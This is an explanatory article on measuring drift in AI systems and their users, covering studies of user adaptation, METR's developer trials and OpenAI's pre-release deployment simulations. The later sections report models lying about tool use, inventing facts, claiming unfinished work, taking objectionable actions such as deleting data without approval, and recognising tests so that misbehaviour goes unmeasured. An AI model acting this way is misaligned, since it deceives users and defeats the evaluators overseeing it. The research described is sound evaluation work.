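Some changes are too gradual to stand out in any single update. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins in metaphors increasingly often from GPT-5.1 onwards. No evaluation failed, and a single mention in an answer was harmless. OpenAI eventually traced the tendency to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had unintentionally given high rewards to such metaphors. By then it had started training GPT-5.5, which showed the same tendency. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

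A company that compares each version only with the one before it can miss this kind of drift. If the shop accepts any update that lowers accuracy by less than 2 points, five updates that each lower it by 1.5 points will all pass, and accuracy will have fallen by 7.5 points. The shop would see the loss if it also compared every new version with the original spring results. To do that, it needs to have kept its questions, the old answers and a grader that still scores answers the same way.

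## Experiments and field studies on how users adapt to AI

Repeated tests of a company's assistant can detect changes in the assistant, but not in its customers. Customers may learn to ask clearer questions and get better answers (helpful learning), or start accepting wrong answers they would once have checked (over-reliance). Staff who work with an AI system may become worse at doing the job without it (loss of skill). Some people use what they have learned to get things the operator does not want to give them (deliberate exploitation).

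A single score cannot capture both over-reliance on AI and loss of skill. Researchers can detect over-reliance by observing what people do when the AI is wrong, but they can detect loss of skill only when people work without it. A team's results with AI can therefore improve for months while its members' own skills decline.

### Better prompts for a better model

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) is the study that most clearly separates a model's improvement from its users' adaptation. In December 2023, the researchers asked each participant to recreate one of 15 target images with one of OpenAI's image generators, which have since been replaced. Participants had up to 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts. Each earned $4, and the top fifth received an $8 bonus.

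The researchers randomly assigned each participant to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 silently rewriting every prompt, and did not tell participants which system they had. The rewriting was the default for software that used DALL-E 3. After exclusions, 1,893 people and 18,560 prompts remained. For each prompt, the researchers generated ten images and used an image-recognition model to measure their average similarity to the target.

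People using DALL-E 3 without automatic rewriting scored 0.0164 higher than those using DALL-E 2, or about 0.19 standard deviations. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer. To find out how much the prompts contributed, Jahani and colleagues ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3. Let Q(m, p) be the average score when model m receives prompts p, with 1 for DALL-E 2 and its users' prompts and 2 for DALL-E 3 and its users' prompts. Then

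Q(m₂, p₂) − Q(m₁, p₁) = [Q(m₂, p₁) − Q(m₁, p₁)] + [Q(m₂, p₂) − Q(m₂, p₁)]

The first bracket, the effect of the model with the old prompts, was 0.0084, or 51% of the gain. The second, the effect of the changed prompts, was 0.0079, or the other 49%. A company that tested DALL-E 3 by replaying old prompts would thus have predicted only about half of the improvement.

As with the shop's loss of accuracy, the split between prompts and model depends on which change is counted first. On DALL-E 2, the DALL-E 3 users' prompts scored only 0.0020 higher than the old ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Counting the prompts first would therefore attribute 12% of the gain to them and 88% to the model. Detailed prompts helped mainly when the model could follow the details. The even split is also imprecise, because the reported p-value of 0.024 implies a 95% range of roughly 0.001 to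 0.015 for the prompting effect.

Automatic rewriting by GPT-4 erased 58% of the improvement. People whose prompts were rewritten scored only 0.0069 above the DALL-E 2 group, slightly less than the gain from running old prompts on DALL-E 3 without rewriting. GPT-4 often added details or changed the meaning, which makes it harder to copy a particular picture. Rewriting might help someone who has only a vague idea and wants an attractive result.

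Better models can also lead people to make less effort. Jahani and colleagues describe quality as 1 − e^(−θsx), where θ is the model's capability, s the user's skill and x the user's effort. If each unit of effort costs k, the best amount is

x* = ln(θs/k) / (θs)

They write that effort rises with capability, but under the formula it does so only while θs is less than about 2.7 times k. With s = 1 and k = 0.1, doubling θ from 0.4 to 0.8 lowers the best effort from 3.5 to 2.6. Quality rises from 0.75 to 0.875, but it would have reached 0.94 if effort had stayed at 3.5. The bonus gave participants a reason to keep trying that ordinary users may not have.

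The experiment's participants also never experienced a model update. The DALL-E 3 group learned the new model from scratch, whereas customers whose model is updated bring habits from the old one.

### Updates that no longer fit learned trust

Those habits include knowing when to trust the system. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues showed that updating an AI to be more accurate can make a person and the AI perform worse as a team. A shorter workshop version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), describes the experiment, a game in which online workers checked boxes for defects with advice from an AI called Marvin, which was right 80% of the time. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. They could also have the correct answer computed,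 but earned nothing for it. To make money, they had to learn which boxes Marvin got wrong.

Suppose Marvin is wrong on every blue square, a fifth of the boxes, and right on all the others. A worker who has learned this accepts its advice on the other 80% and earns an average of 3.2 cents per box. An update then raises Marvin's accuracy to 85%, but all its errors are now on boxes that are not blue squares. If the worker still accepts the advice on everything except blue squares, they earn 4 cents on 65% of boxes and lose 16 cents on 15%, so their average earnings fall to 0.2 cents per box. If the errors had all stayed on blue squares, the worker would still have earned 3.2 cents per box.

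In the experiment, each worker checked 150 boxes, and the update came halfway through. Teams whose update introduced new kinds of error did worse than teams with no update, while those whose update only removed errors did better. Performance settled again as workers learned the new pattern. But the workers found out immediately whether each decision was right. A doctor who must wait a month to learn whether a patient returned to hospital would take much longer to adjust.

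Bansal and colleagues measure the compatibility of a new model h₂ with an old one h₁ by

C(h₁, h₂) = Σ_x A(x, h₁) A(x, h₂) / Σ_x A(x, h₁)

where A is 1 if the model gets case x right and 0 otherwise. This is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. Unlike a count of all changed outcomes, it does not penalise an update for correcting mistakes.

Ordinary retraining can score badly on this measure. When Bansal and colleagues increased the training data for a simple model of hospital deaths from 200 to 5,000 cases, its AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but its compatibility with the old model was only 0.40. Real updates may start from a better-trained model and change less. Penalizing new errors during training improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy at first, but further improvements reduced accuracy more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020)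 improved this trade-off in simulations by fitting the penalty to individual users.

#### What users notice

Later work suggests that people often cannot tell when a model has changed. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) had 252 people search for matches to American Civil War portraits. Each person did eight searches, with results supplied at random by an old or a new face-recognition model. Asked whether the model had changed since the previous search, participants were right 48.9% of the time. They reported a change in 57% of cases when the model had changed and in 62% when it had not. User complaints helped developers find the faulty updates described earlier, but an individual's impression that a model has changed can be no more accurate than guessing.

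The new model led people to scroll through about 12 fewer results per search and made them more likely to declare a match, while believing that the model had changed made almost no difference to their behaviour. Mohanty and colleagues call the improvement in team performance minimal, because participants found 63% of the true matches in the new model's results, compared with 56% in the old model's. These percentages exclude matches that the model never retrieved. The old model retrieved 54% of all true matches and the new one 76%, so multiplying the rates suggests that the share of all true matches found by the team rose from roughly 30% to 48%.

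This experiment gave people little time to form the kind of trust that Bansal and colleagues studied. In a second study, ten regular users of a photo-identification site knew that a new model was available and could switch between it and the old one for two weeks. They preferred the new model for 54 photos, the old one for 27 and both for 19. Their explanations of how the models differed contradicted each other. Some thought the old model was slower, although retrieval times were identical.

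Even a temporary fault can leave people with the wrong level of trust in an AI. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), people bet up to 10 cents on whether a simulated AI, which stated its confidence, had answered correctly. One group saw ten ordinary answers, five that were confidently wrong and then 45 more ordinary ones. After the fault, this group bet about 5 cents on average and earned 4.0 cents per question, while a group that never saw the fault bet about 7 cents and earned 5.2. The first group's bets were no larger near the end of the session than soon after the fault. Sessions lasted about seven minutes, so it is unclear how long the effect would persist in ordinary use.

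People can also keep trusting an AI too much. According to *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), Zhang and colleagues found that users often kept their trust when an update made a system worse, and Pareek and colleagues found that simply telling users about an update could help repair trust after failures. What people learn on one task may not suit the next. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) argues for tracking people's expectations as well as whether they follow the AI's advice. It uses 7,200 decisions by 240 people on grammar, travel planning and questions about images.

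### Skill when the AI is switched off

The most discussed evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and an AI can mark possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of this loss, by Budzyń and colleagues in 2025. The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres and compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI.

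The share of these examinations that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other recorded factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

Budzyń and colleagues did not assign AI at random, and the review names time trends, seasonal variation and changes in case mix as other possible explanations. Case mix matters because the result compares only examinations without AI. If doctors tended to use the new tool on patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the patients examined without it would have fewer. Statistical adjustment can correct only for recorded differences between patients.

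A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a growth of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
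| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped inexperienced doctors while they had it. The difference between the first and last periods was not statistically significant for either group. For the inexperienced doctors, the difference almost disappeared after adjustment for the patients and other factors.

The two studies can both be right. Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided work while doctors were using AI in other examinations, whereas Pedersen and colleagues measured it after removing the AI. A loss of attention could fade once doctors know that no tool will help them. The Norwegian result also does not rule out a real decline, because its uncertainty range for experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points. Those doctors had not measurably benefited from the AI and may hardly have relied on it. Among inexperienced doctors, improvement from many months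 of ordinary practice could have hidden a loss.

A hospital planning for an outage needs to know how doctors perform when the AI suddenly becomes unavailable, and the Polish comparison comes closer to measuring this. Testing for over-reliance, a separate problem, would require checking whether doctors miss more growths that the AI fails to mark.

### Developers who did not want to work without AI

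Software development shows how adaptation can interfere with an experiment. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks on large projects that they had worked on for five years on average. They listed each task before a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI, and the researchers estimated

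S = E[time with AI allowed] / E[time with AI disallowed] − 1

Allowing AI increased completion time by 19%, with a range from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected a 24% reduction, and afterwards they still believed that AI had shortened their work by 20%. Users' own estimates are therefore weak evidence of how much a tool helps.

The developers used early-2025 tools, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Becker and colleagues found signs that the developers' familiarity with their projects, the projects' size and the AI's unreliability contributed to the slowdown. They saw no clear learning effect over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. In a comment that Willison quotes on his weblog, one of the study's authors accepts that some skills may take hundreds of hours to acquire.

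The same comment points to a problem with the ratio S. If a task takes 90 minutes with AI and 100 without, S is −10%. If developers lose skill and need 120 minutes without AI, S becomes −25%, even though the task still takes 90 minutes with AI. A larger measured benefit can therefore come from a better tool, better use of it or worse unaided work.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and METR (2026) reported results from more than 800 tasks. Allowing AI now reduced completion time by 18% for the returning developers (from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). METR thinks AI probably helped developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers the trial very weak evidence of how much more.

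The main reason is that more developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they withheld some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed to the refusals.

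Random assignment cannot correct for tasks that never enter the trial. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 50% on the other half, and all the tasks would take equally long without AI. The average saving is 27.5%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks with the 50% saving, the trial will measure an average saving of 20%, however many tasks it includes. METR therefore regards its estimates as likely lower bounds.

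Problems also arose after tasks were assigned. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long a task had taken. Some also produced work of different quality with AI, so two tasks finished in the same time were not necessarily equally valuable.

Surveys don't require people to give up AI, but they reintroduce the problem of self-assessment. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the gap found earlier between believed and measured effects. METR suspects that the highest estimates are exaggerated.

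### What each design can separate

Random assignment makes groups alike at the start, apart from chance differences, so Jahani and colleagues had good evidence that access to DALL-E 3 caused the higher scores, though only for willing participants and sessions of up to 25 minutes. Before-and-after records can cover ordinary work over much longer periods, but they mix the effect of AI with the effects of everything else that changed. A comparison group helps separate these effects. If detection fell by six points at hospitals that introduced AI and by four at similar hospitals that had not yet done so, only two points could be attributed to AI. Introducing AI at different hospitals in a random order would strengthen this comparison.

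Repeated trials can show whether an effect has changed if the people and tasks stay comparable. Even a perfect repeat of METR's trial would not show why the effect changed, because the tools and the developers' experience both changed between the two dates. An experiment could separate these two causes by giving randomly chosen people access several months before others, and then randomly assigning everyone the old or new version. Jahani and colleagues could run old prompts on a new model afterwards because prompts can be resubmitted, but a developer who has already fixed a bug can't repeat the task as if it were new.

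None of these experiments measured deliberate exploitation. Participants earned more by doing what the researchers wanted, whereas some users of a live service want results its operator would refuse. In the logs, exploitation can look like helpful learning, because in both cases people try different requests and keep using the ones that work. To tell them apart, the online shop would have to check whether the customers who now get more vouchers are entitled to them. When it closes a loophole, customers may look for another, which is the kind of feedback that performative prediction describes.

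Exploitation also makes randomised experiments harder to run, because users share what they find. If half of the shop's customers get a new assistant and tell the other half about a trick that works on both versions, the behaviour of both groups will change and the comparison will understate the effect. The shop could reduce this problem by assigning whole countries to one version or the other, but it would then have far fewer units to compare.

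## Forecasts made before release and checked against later use

Repeated tests and user experiments measure a change after it has happened. A company deciding whether to release a model or accept its supplier's update would like to know beforehand how the new model will behave with its users. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method for estimating this, which it calls deployment simulation, and compared its estimates with how models behaved after release.

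The method replays old conversations with the new model. As Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe it, there are five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the old model's reply and everything after it.
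2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the live service.
3. Run an automated search through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading prompts to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

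In the notation used for the shop's assistant, the forecast for one kind of misbehaviour is

F = Σ_h p_old(h) Σ_y π_new(y | h) u(h, y)

where h is a conversation up to the user's latest message, y is the reply, and u is 1 if the grader flags the reply and 0 otherwise. The rate after release has p_new in place of p_old. The forecast therefore accounts for the model update but assumes that people will send the new model the same messages as the old one. This can be a costly assumption. In the image experiment by Jahani and colleagues, replaying old prompts on the newer model predicted only about half of the improvement.

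### Forecasts for the GPT-5 series

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations were with versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before answering. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the rest were forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a web search. GPT-5 did the grading.

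The conversations came only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and conversations with file attachments, so a shop that uses the model through the API can't assume the rates apply to its own customers.

OpenAI already used sets of difficult prompts for its launch decisions. The prompts came from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Nine of the 20 categories have such a set. Over three releases, the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases across these nine categories. Simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the difficult prompts predicted 7 (54%).

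Extremist content accounts for much of this gap. Three of the 13 changes were in this category, and the difficult prompts predicted no change each time because no model had failed any of the ones about extremism. Of the other 10 changes, simulation predicted 9 correctly and the difficult prompts 7.

A developer also cannot know before release which changes will turn out to be large. Across all 27 changes, simulation got the direction right 20 times and the difficult prompts did so 16 times. Simulation's accuracy when it forecasts a large change may be more useful for a release decision. By the rates in the paper's appendix, simulation forecast a large change 12 times and got the direction right in 10 of those cases.

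Simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) measures error by dividing the larger of the forecast and real rates by the smaller, so forecasts of 5 and 20 are both wrong by a factor of 2 if the real rate is 10. The median error over all the releases was 1.5, and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some of this correlation is easy to achieve, since invented facts are far more common than extremist content in every release, and any forecast that reflected this would correlate well.

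Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it also hides the grader's mistakes. If GPT-5 misses half of all deceptive replies in both the simulation and the real conversations, the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is twice as high. For many kinds of deception, the grader relies on the model's written reasoning, so it may miss more as models get better at hiding their intentions.

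### Comparison with last period's rates

The simplest forecast is that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, this meant using the rates measured for GPT-5.2. Simulation came closer than this forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 in a one-sided test for an improvement).

The score was the average negative log-likelihood, which penalises a forecast p for making the observed result improbable:

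−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

where N is the number of real replies and K is the number that the grader flagged. Under this rule, getting a common behaviour wrong by a factor of 2 costs more than getting a rare one wrong by the same factor. Three behaviours therefore almost entirely determined the result: lying about tools, where simulation did much better than the old rate, and invented facts and calculator hacking, where it did much worse. The table gives these and three others, as rates per 100,000 replies.

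| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. The forecast was so far below GPT-5.2's rate that it implied the behaviour would almost disappear, but the rate tripled.

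Simulation was more useful where behaviour changed. It had a smaller error than the old rate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9, because errors in the simulation led it to predict changes that did not happen. A developer who wants early warning of a sharp increase might accept these false predictions, but one who wants the most accurate estimate for every behaviour would have little reason to prefer simulation to last month's figures.

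#### When the forecasts were made

Williams and colleagues publicly registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April. People had been using GPT-5.4 for weeks by then, but the team did not look at the results until the next day. They later found two mistakes that had both favoured simulation, one in the estimates from difficult prompts and one in GPT-5.2's recorded rate for invented facts.

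| Version of the analysis | Better than GPT-5.2's rates | Better than difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April, results still unseen | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Final, with mistakes corrected | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The only forecasts made before release did not clearly beat either alternative. The final advantage over the difficult prompts is only just statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the researchers say it does not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the results. The difficult prompts were also a weak comparison for forecasting rates, because the researchers converted test scores into forecasts by fitting a separate line for each behaviour through only three earlier models.

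### Why the largest errors arose

A forecast for GPT-5.4 can be wrong because people sent it different messages from those they had sent GPT-5.2. It can also be wrong because the simulation did not run the model in the same way as the live service. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 through the simulation again, this time on conversations from its own release. Let F_old be the rate in the simulation with GPT-5.2's conversations, F_new the rate with GPT-5.4's conversations, and R the real rate. Then

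F_old / R = (F_old / F_new) × (F_new / R)

F_old / F_new measures the effect of using different conversations, since the model and the simulation are the same. Apart from chance, F_new / R measures the effect of the mismatch between the simulation and the live service, since the model and the source of the conversations are the same. If the older conversations doubled the estimate and the mismatch halved it, the two errors would cancel out and the forecast would be exactly right by luck.

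The mismatch mattered more for the behaviours with the largest errors. If the simulation had matched the live service perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the mismatch must account for a factor of at least 8 in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live service, a difference they have since corrected. Tool results are harder to reproduce, because a web search repeated weeks later can return different pages.

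OpenAI regards this as good news, because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what users will do. But the real GPT-5.4 conversations came from the second and third weeks after release. That gave people little time to learn what the new model could do, so the result is weak evidence about slower kinds of user adaptation.

A developer can measure the mismatch before a release by simulating the old model on its own conversations and comparing the result with its real rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports this check for GPT-5.5, with a median error of a factor of 1.2 for prohibited content and 1.5 for deceptive and similar behaviour. To forecast changes, OpenAI then compared simulations of GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, so that shared bias would cancel out. This works only if the bias affects both models equally, which it may not. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026)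 says the company suspected that removing personal details from conversations was producing false flags for invented facts, possibly at different rates for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

The GPT-5.5 card, published in April, also contained forecasts for that model, but OpenAI could not fairly check them later because it had changed the simulation. Such changes can have a large effect. In April, OpenAI forecast that about 56 in every 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies would break its harassment rules. In July, it forecast 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6, but simulating both models with the July method showed no significant difference in harassment. Most of the apparent improvement therefore probably came from changes in measurement. To check a forecast later, a developer has to keep the old version of the whole procedure running, including the grading prompts.

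### Which weeks to sample

Williams and colleagues forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour using GPT-5.2 conversations from 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026. They measured its actual behaviour from 12 March, when even the newest of those conversations was almost six weeks old. A long window covers more kinds of use and is less sensitive to seasonal effects, but later analysis suggested that a more recent one might have worked better.

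That analysis compared the week-to-week variation in each misbehaviour's rate within a release with the change in that rate between successive releases. The median variation within a release was larger, so for a typical behaviour, the choice of week could matter more than the choice between two successive models. Above the 75th percentile, changes between releases were larger than variation within a release, so the largest changes came with new models.

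Only some of the weekly changes come from users. OpenAI also changed the system prompt and other settings during each release, and these changes count as model updates. Chance also adds variation. With about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations spread over seven weeks, a behaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies would appear only about three times a week.

A developer should sample the most recent weeks if the weekly changes are real and last for some time, but a longer window is better if they are mostly noise. Han and colleagues' method addresses this trade-off. If an edit to the system prompt had changed the rate, new conversations would not help, but running the simulation with the current prompt would.

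### Older public conversations

Outside researchers cannot see ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024 that Seegmiller and Preum used to study changes in prompts. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

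Conversations two to three years old thus still carried useful information about new models. Age does not fully explain the difference between 2.44 and 1.75. People in WildChat had agreed to make their conversations public in return for free access, so they may have avoided sensitive subjects. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that the conversations were also short. About two thirds of those in their sample contained no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

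Averages overstate how dependable WildChat is for any single behaviour. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, which added two older models, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were much larger for six behaviours connected with tool use and longer tasks, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. People rarely asked for such work in 2023, so WildChat contains few situations where a model could misbehave this way.

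Outsiders usually cannot read a model's full reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for deceptive and similar behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding it mattered most for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled, which makes sense because the reply alone may not show that the model was unsure.

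WildChat may be more reliable for ranking models than for forecasting rates. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 judge replies from 15 models made by four companies. Eleven of those models also had published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents high-stakes test scenarios. The ranking based on WildChat's ordinary conversations agreed with Petri's on 53 of 55 pairs of models. Sheahan and Carroll think that WildChat may pick up a tendency that extends to high-stakes situations, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday faults. In the second case, the agreement would be weak evidence of how models behave when the stakes are high.

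### When models can tell a test from real use

A test can also mislead because the model behaves differently when it recognises one. Let s be the share of test cases that the model recognises, m_1 its rate of misbehaviour when it thinks it is being tested and m_0 its rate when it thinks the situation is real. The test then measures

s × m_1 + (1 − s) × m_0

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99% of the test cases, the measured rate is 0.1%. If it recognises 5%, the measured rate is 9.5%, close to the 10% rate in situations it takes to be real.

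To measure how well GPT-5.2 could distinguish evaluations from real use, Williams and colleagues gave a fresh copy of the model a complete record of a conversation or task and asked which it came from. The model classified between 98.9% and 100% of the records from traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Many of the tests had obvious signs in their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that the model mistook for tests involved people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

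A model that can identify a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, and a model that notices one may not act on it. In tests for scheming (covertly working against a developer's wishes), GPT-5.2 explicitly mentioned being evaluated in its reasoning in 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Nearly all of these mentions came from one sabotage test, which supplied more than half the cases and had a rate of 44%. Most of the other scheming tests had rates below 5%. The problem is therefore serious for some tests and small for others, at least judging by the model's written reasoning.

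OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports simulations of 54,218 coding tasks that the company's employees had given to AI agents. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulations, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger version of the previous model. In the original records, which came from several models, the rate was 0.76%. Astra took 53% fewer seriously objectionable actions than Sol (34 against 73). The reduction was 57% when OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model's reasoning showed awareness, so expressed awareness does not explain Astra's better result, although unexpressed awareness still could.

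Apollo Research, an outside organisation, tested Astra in scenarios designed to tempt it into deception or sabotage. Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41% to 51% of cases, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned, given this awareness and the short time available for testing.

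### Simulating agents that use tools

An agent can read files, run programs and change other systems, so letting an unreleased model repeat old tasks on live systems could cause the harm the simulation is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave the second model the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it was then, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

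To test the result, the researchers showed another model, the judge, a real and a simulated version of the same task and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had none of this help and 49.5% when it had all of it, almost the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had spent eight rounds improving both the simulator and the judge's instructions. Later results were worse, at 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for Astra.

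One forecast of this kind has been roughly checked against later use. Before GPT-5.6's public release, OpenAI predicted from simulation that Sol would take seriously objectionable actions, such as deleting data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of employees' use of Sol showed increases similar in size to those predicted. However, some of the conversations behind the forecast came from an unfinished version of Sol, which made the test easier than predicting the behaviour of a model that nobody had yet used.

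### Behaviour that old conversations do not contain

Each simulation produces only one new reply, so it can't show how a user would respond to that reply or how months of use would change what the user asks for. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but those experiments were preliminary.

Sample size also limits what a simulation can find. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, and the automated search could still miss it. The evidence that the search works comes from one case, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. A later search of simulated conversations showed that the method would have found it before release. That behaviour was fairly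 common, so the search could still miss rarer ones.

The tests cover successive versions of similar models, so they also provide no evidence about sudden changes in what a model can do. If the shop's new assistant were the first that could issue refunds, the old conversations would contain few attempts to talk it into an undeserved one, because customers had no reason to try. The shop could write such conversations itself, but it would again be relying on invented cases, which the assistant might recognise as a test.

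## Experiments that vary the wording, grader and settings of an evaluation

OpenAI checked its forecasts with a single grader and a fixed set of grading prompts. Another grader or a reworded prompt might have produced different rates both before and after release. Researchers test how much such choices matter by keeping the system fixed, changing a detail that the evaluation description does not specify, and checking whether the scores, the ranking or the final decision changes.

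Any of these can change without the others. Suppose the online shop tests three assistants, which score 88%, 85% and 70%, and will deploy the best one if it reaches 80%. A stricter grader gives them 78%, 75% and 60%. The ranking is the same, but the shop deploys none of them. Another grader gives them 86%, 87% and 70%. These are close to the original scores, but the shop deploys the second assistant instead of the first.

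### Wording of the task

An early experiment changed only the layout of prompts. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a grammar that generates equivalent formats, for example by putting a label such as "Passage" in capitals or changing the punctuation after it. Their tool, FormatSpread, measures

spread = max_i m(p_i) − min_i m(p_i)

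where m(p_i) is a model's accuracy with format p_i. With ten random formats for each of 53 tasks, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest reported difference, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. Rankings changed too. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points under one format, the order reversed by at least as much under another format 14% of the time.

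Sclar and colleagues mostly scored a model by checking which permitted answer it gave the highest probability. Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of the reported sensitivity comes from such scoring methods. A model might answer correctly in its own words and still give a low probability to the exact text the scoring program expects.

The researchers tested four open models and three commercial ones on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. They scored the responses with conventional methods (probabilities for multiple-choice questions and matching rules for free text) and with a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which judged whether a response meant the same as the correct answer. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates fell from 28 points with conventional scoring to 0.5 with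 the language-model grader. Rank correlation between templates is 1 when the models' order never changes, and its average for the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

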